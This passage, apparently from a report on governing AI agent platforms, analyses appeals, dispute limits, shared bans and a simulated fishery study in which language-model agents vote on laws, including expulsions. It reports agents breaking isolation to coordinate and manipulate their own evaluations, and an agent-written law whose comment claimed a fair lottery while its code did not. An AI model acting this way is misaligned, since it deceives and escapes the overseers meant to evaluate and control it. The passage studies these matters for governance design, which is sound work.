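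An arbiter who looks only at procedure will also miss some errors. If every reviewer believes the same false claim, even a fair discussion will reach the wrong result. A new panel helps only if its members think differently from the first panel's. If the first panel wrongly convicted 10% of honest agents, and a second panel independently made mistakes at the same rate, 1% of honest agents would remain wrongly convicted after appeal. If the second panel ran on the same model and repeated 70% of the first panel's mistakes, the figure would be 7%. Törnberg likewise warns that appeals can reproduce existing biases unless they are independent.

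### Penalties during an appeal

Johnson's protocol hides dangerous content during a review instead of deleting it. A host can likewise keep a suspension in force during a review if the agent might do serious harm, and postpone any penalty it can't undo, such as paying out a deposit or deleting the agent's past work.

An operator can win an appeal too late for it to help. If a suspension lasts two weeks and the appeal takes three, the agent serves the whole penalty before anyone rules on it. But if the host lifted every suspension on appeal, every violator would have a reason to appeal. A reviewer could instead briefly review the case within a day or two and decide whether the suspension should continue until the full hearing. For a minor violation, the agent could keep working at a tenth of its usual speed in the meantime.

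### Limits on appeals

Agents can write appeals quickly. Johnson limits how many disputes one agent may file in a given period and how many times anyone may dispute the same entry. An agent loses reputation if its dispute is rejected as frivolous and gains some if it gets a bad entry removed.

A limit on disputes per agent is easy to evade. If each agent may file three disputes a week, an operator with 500 agents can file 1,500 a week, which would take reviewers 750 hours at half an hour per dispute. A host should therefore count disputes by operator.

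The limit per entry has a different weakness, which is that an operator could use it to protect a false entry. Once an entry reaches its maximum number of disputes, it stays unchanged until a person reviews it. With a maximum of three, the operator could have its own agents file three weak disputes, after which nobody could file a serious one. The agents would lose some reputation, but the protocol also rewards the author of an entry that survives a dispute. Johnson recognises that operators might stage disputes to collect this reward and suggests capping it. A host could also count only disputes that bring new evidence towards the limit.

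For appeals against penalties, a refundable fee may work better than a loss of reputation, because an operator whose agent faces expulsion has little reputation left to lose. Suppose an appeal costs $20 and the host returns the money if the operator wins. An operator with an 80% chance of winning would pay $4 on average, while one with a 2% chance would pay $19.60. The first appeal could be free for operators whose identity the host has verified, so that a student doesn't have to pay to correct a mistake. All of this is untested, because the dispute limits never took effect in Johnson's simulation.

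### Agents that write their own laws

If many appeals against the same rule succeed, the rule probably needs to change. One option is to let the agents change it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests this in a simulated fishery called GovSim-SelfGovern.

Five agents running on the same language model share a lake for up to 12 rounds. In each round they fish, discuss the results and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the current situation and shows the voters what would change. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

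The fish that remain after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven tons a round, so the five agents need 35 in total. An agent that falls short and has no savings starves and leaves the game permanently. When the lake can hold 100 tons, the group can safely catch 50 a round. In a second version the capacity falls to 65 tons, and everyone has just enough if the agents save fish early on. In the harshest version it falls to 56 tons, which allows a catch of 28, enough for only four agents.

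Rehm ran each version 40 times with laws and 40 times without, using eight models. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents do not count as starved.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, the improvement from 21 runs to 30 would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and each additional one increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. After correction for this, the improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.211). When fish were scarce, there was hardly any improvement.

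The agents often proposed laws that would have left fewer agents to feed, but they voted nearly all of them down. Across all three versions, they made 2,171 proposals. About 17% would have immediately expelled at least one agent named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed. By comparison, 35% of the proposals to limit catches passed.

When Rehm gave the group a food reserve of 100 tons in the harshest version, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, ten of them with all five agents still present. When the models could reason at length before acting, 11 runs also succeeded, but all 11 succeeded by removing members. Six runs succeeded when a single agent could enact laws without a vote, even though every expulsion law then took effect. Similarly, a host short of reviewers might resolve a dispute over which agents to exclude by recruiting more reviewers.

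### What voters see on the ballot

The laws in these runs differed in many ways, so the voting records alone don't show why expulsions failed. Rehm therefore took one law from an earlier run and had the models vote on altered versions of it. The law limited catches when fish ran low and expelled any agent that could not catch enough to survive. The models cast 8% of their votes in favour when the law would expel someone at once and the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only if the fish stock fell further and the ballot listed no victim.

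Those two ballots differed both in timing and in whether they named anyone. A follow-up separated the two.

| When the expulsion happens | Approval, victim not named | Approval, victim named |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| In a future shortage | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delay made a larger difference than naming the victim, which mattered mainly when the voter was the victim. In that case, naming the victim of a delayed expulsion cut approval from 54% to 15%, compared with a drop from 56% to 51% when the victim was someone else.

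Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most knew what they were approving. When the ballot showed the law's full code instead of a summary, approval fell for both versions, but the delayed one still received about eight times as much support as the other.

Before a vote on a rule, the host should therefore show voters how the rule would work in likely future conditions as well as today. Suppose an encyclopedia proposes to suspend the least accurate agents whenever more than 3,000 edits await review. If the backlog is short now, a preview using current data would show no effect. Applying the rule to last year's records might show that it would have suspended 40 agents, 30 of them from small operators. The host could publish these totals without names, so that voters would think less about their own agents when judging the rule.

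It should also check that the summary matches the code. In the harshest version, only one law that expelled several agents at once passed. A comment in its code described a fair lottery, but the code favoured the newest members. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, and the run then reached the end without starvation.

Rehm tested due process with a simpler law that expelled one agent. Some voters first read a note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The note reduced approval for expelling another agent from 50% to 22.5%, while telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive reduced it only to about 40%. The note about procedure lowered approval in all eight models, so agents seem to respond to procedural rules.

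But more than a fifth of the votes were for the proposed expulsion, even though it met none of the conditions in the note. A host shouldn't rely on voters to enforce due process. It can have software or a person confirm that there was a warning and evidence before an expulsion goes to a vote. Letting members vote only on general rules and leaving individual cases to a hearing would be safer still.

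Other notes changed the votes even more. In the harshest version, 34% of agents accepted their own expulsion when they had no note. This rose to 91% with a note that praised sacrifice and promised a reward for it, and fell to 2.5% with a note that told agents to put their own survival first. On a real platform, operators write their agents' instructions, so an operator could probably decide how its agents vote. Letting agents govern themselves by vote may therefore give control to the operators with the most agents.

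The study used small groups, only a few laws and mostly mid-sized models. It also examined expulsions caused by scarcity, and agents may vote differently when a member has broken a rule.

### Three answers to who should rule

Research on self-governing software began well before language models. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes how researchers turned Ostrom's first six principles into logic that a computer can run. Clear boundaries became rules for access and roles, participation became a voting procedure, and dispute settlement became a procedure for argument and arbitration. In simulations that Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis published in 2012, agents could demand more than they needed, hold back contributions or take more than their share. Institutions that included more of the principles were more likely to keep their members and sustain the resource.

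This is evidence that the principles can work together as software. But those agents followed programmed strategies, and Rehm's results give reason to doubt that language models will vote for what their group needs.

Pitt and Mertzani also raise a logical problem, the paradox of self-amendment. If members may change any rule, they may change the rule on amendments to forbid further amendments, and it is then unclear whether they may still reverse this. Pitt and Mertzani specify in advance which parts of the rules can change. For example, agents on an encyclopedia might be allowed to set the daily edit limit between 100 and 500, but not to change who may vote.

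Another answer is to give the decision to the people the rules affect. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, often use it in secret, and may settle the question of access privately before the public has debated it. It proposes that people ordinarily be able to send an agent wherever they may go themselves. It also proposes that platforms disclose how they treat agents, that agents disclose whom they act for, and that any restriction address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means.

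A vote among operators and users needs a rule on who may vote. One vote per agent would reward whoever ran the most copies, so each operator should get one vote instead. Requiring a minimum stake would keep out throwaway accounts but can exclude most of the community. Ostrom reports that in the Spanish irrigation district of Alicante, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. Larger owners got no extra votes, and the same rule would help prevent big operators from dominating. Readers and customers who run no agents would need seats of their own.

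The majority required to change a rule also affects how fast a community can adapt. When rising wages changed the economics of Swiss alpine villages, those that needed unanimity to amend their rules adjusted more slowly than the others. AI agents change much faster than alpine farming, so if any single operator could veto an amendment, the rules might be out of date most of the time.

Törnberg gives people the strongest role. In his view, agents may decide how to do a task, but humans must keep authority over its purpose and over which risks are acceptable, and must answer to those affected. He points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. They did this partly to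 manipulate their own evaluations, which shows that agents can cooperate effectively towards an end that no person chose.

Törnberg proposes seven principles, one of which is human direction. Under the others, participants should contribute to what they use, and those in authority should be open to challenge. Institutions should separate functions that call for different judgments, preserve independent views, reward the correction of errors, and test and revise their own rules.

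For that purpose he proposes experiments that are difficult to run with people. Researchers would give matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, but different rules. They could compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing, for example, or vary several rules at once to see how the rules interact. They would separately measure what each group achieved and whether it stayed within its mandate, since a rule might improve one and damage the other. MoltJournal, with its public log and machine-readable constitution, is meant to show that such experiments are feasible, but none has been reported from it yet.

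Comparing rules reliably may take many groups. Assuming six comparisons and independent groups, a researcher would need about 105 groups under each rule, compared with Rehm's 40, to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in survival from 52.5% to 75%. Running that many groups is expensive with people but affordable with agents. Törnberg notes, though, that experiments can show whether agents pursue a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

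Ostrom's levels of rules suggest how to combine these positions. People would decide what the institution is for and who has a vote. Operators and users would set rules such as edit limits and penalties. Agents could draft those rules, test them on past records, and adjust minor settings within fixed bounds. There is little reason to give agents more authority while their votes depend so much on how their instructions are worded.

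### Bans that several platforms share

An operator that loses access to one marketplace can often move to another, which weakens every host's penalties. If hosts recognised one another's bans, the operator would have more to lose. In the earlier example of fake reviews, a ban without a deposit had to cost the operator at least $200 to deter it. If the operator values access to each marketplace at $20, a ban from one would not deter it, but a ban from ten would cost it $200, which is just enough, provided it could not return to any of them cheaply.

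Sharing bans would also protect the other marketplaces sooner. If each of the ten hosts takes ten weeks to expel a violator, one that moves from host to host can operate for 100 weeks, compared with ten weeks if the hosts share bans.

When hosts copy each other's bans, mistaken bans spread as easily as justified ones. Suppose each of ten hosts wrongly bans 2% of honest agents a year, independently of the others. An honest agent that works on all ten can expect to lose 0.2 memberships a year if hosts act alone. If they copy every ban automatically, it has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of losing all ten, for an expected loss of about 1.8 memberships a year, about nine times as many.

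Requiring two independent findings before a ban spreads would reduce that chance to about 1.6%, though violators would remain active longer. If one host bans an agent because another did, a third host should not count the two bans as independent findings. Two hosts that use the same detection software may also make the same mistake, so their findings may not be independent either.

*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studied contests in which artists who took commissions online and were suspected of using AI had to prove that they could draw. The informal verdicts spread through blacklists and public warnings, and some artists who lost also had their platform certification removed after mass complaints. When an accused artist withdrew, people often took it as a confession. Yet the sanctions were weak against anyone willing to start again. As one participant put it, "if he can open one new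 account he can open five". A verdict could therefore harm an honest artist with an established name more than a cheat with a new one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes proportional restrictions, a more careful model because each host would apply them only after someone had verified the breach. If another site proved that an agent had posted false listings, a marketplace might stop the agent from selling while an encyclopedia let it keep repairing links. Hosts would need to share the evidence along with the verdict. Brandes warns that readers read too much into a status when they can't see its limits, which could easily happen with "banned".

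Hosts that share bans would need to share corrections too. The host that issued a ban could keep a list of everyone who received it and notify them when an appeal succeeds. Each shared ban could also lapse after, say, 30 days unless the original host renewed it, so a wrongly banned agent would regain access even if a correction never arrived. Someone outside the group should be able to hear appeals, because large hosts could otherwise use a common list to exclude a competitor's agents.
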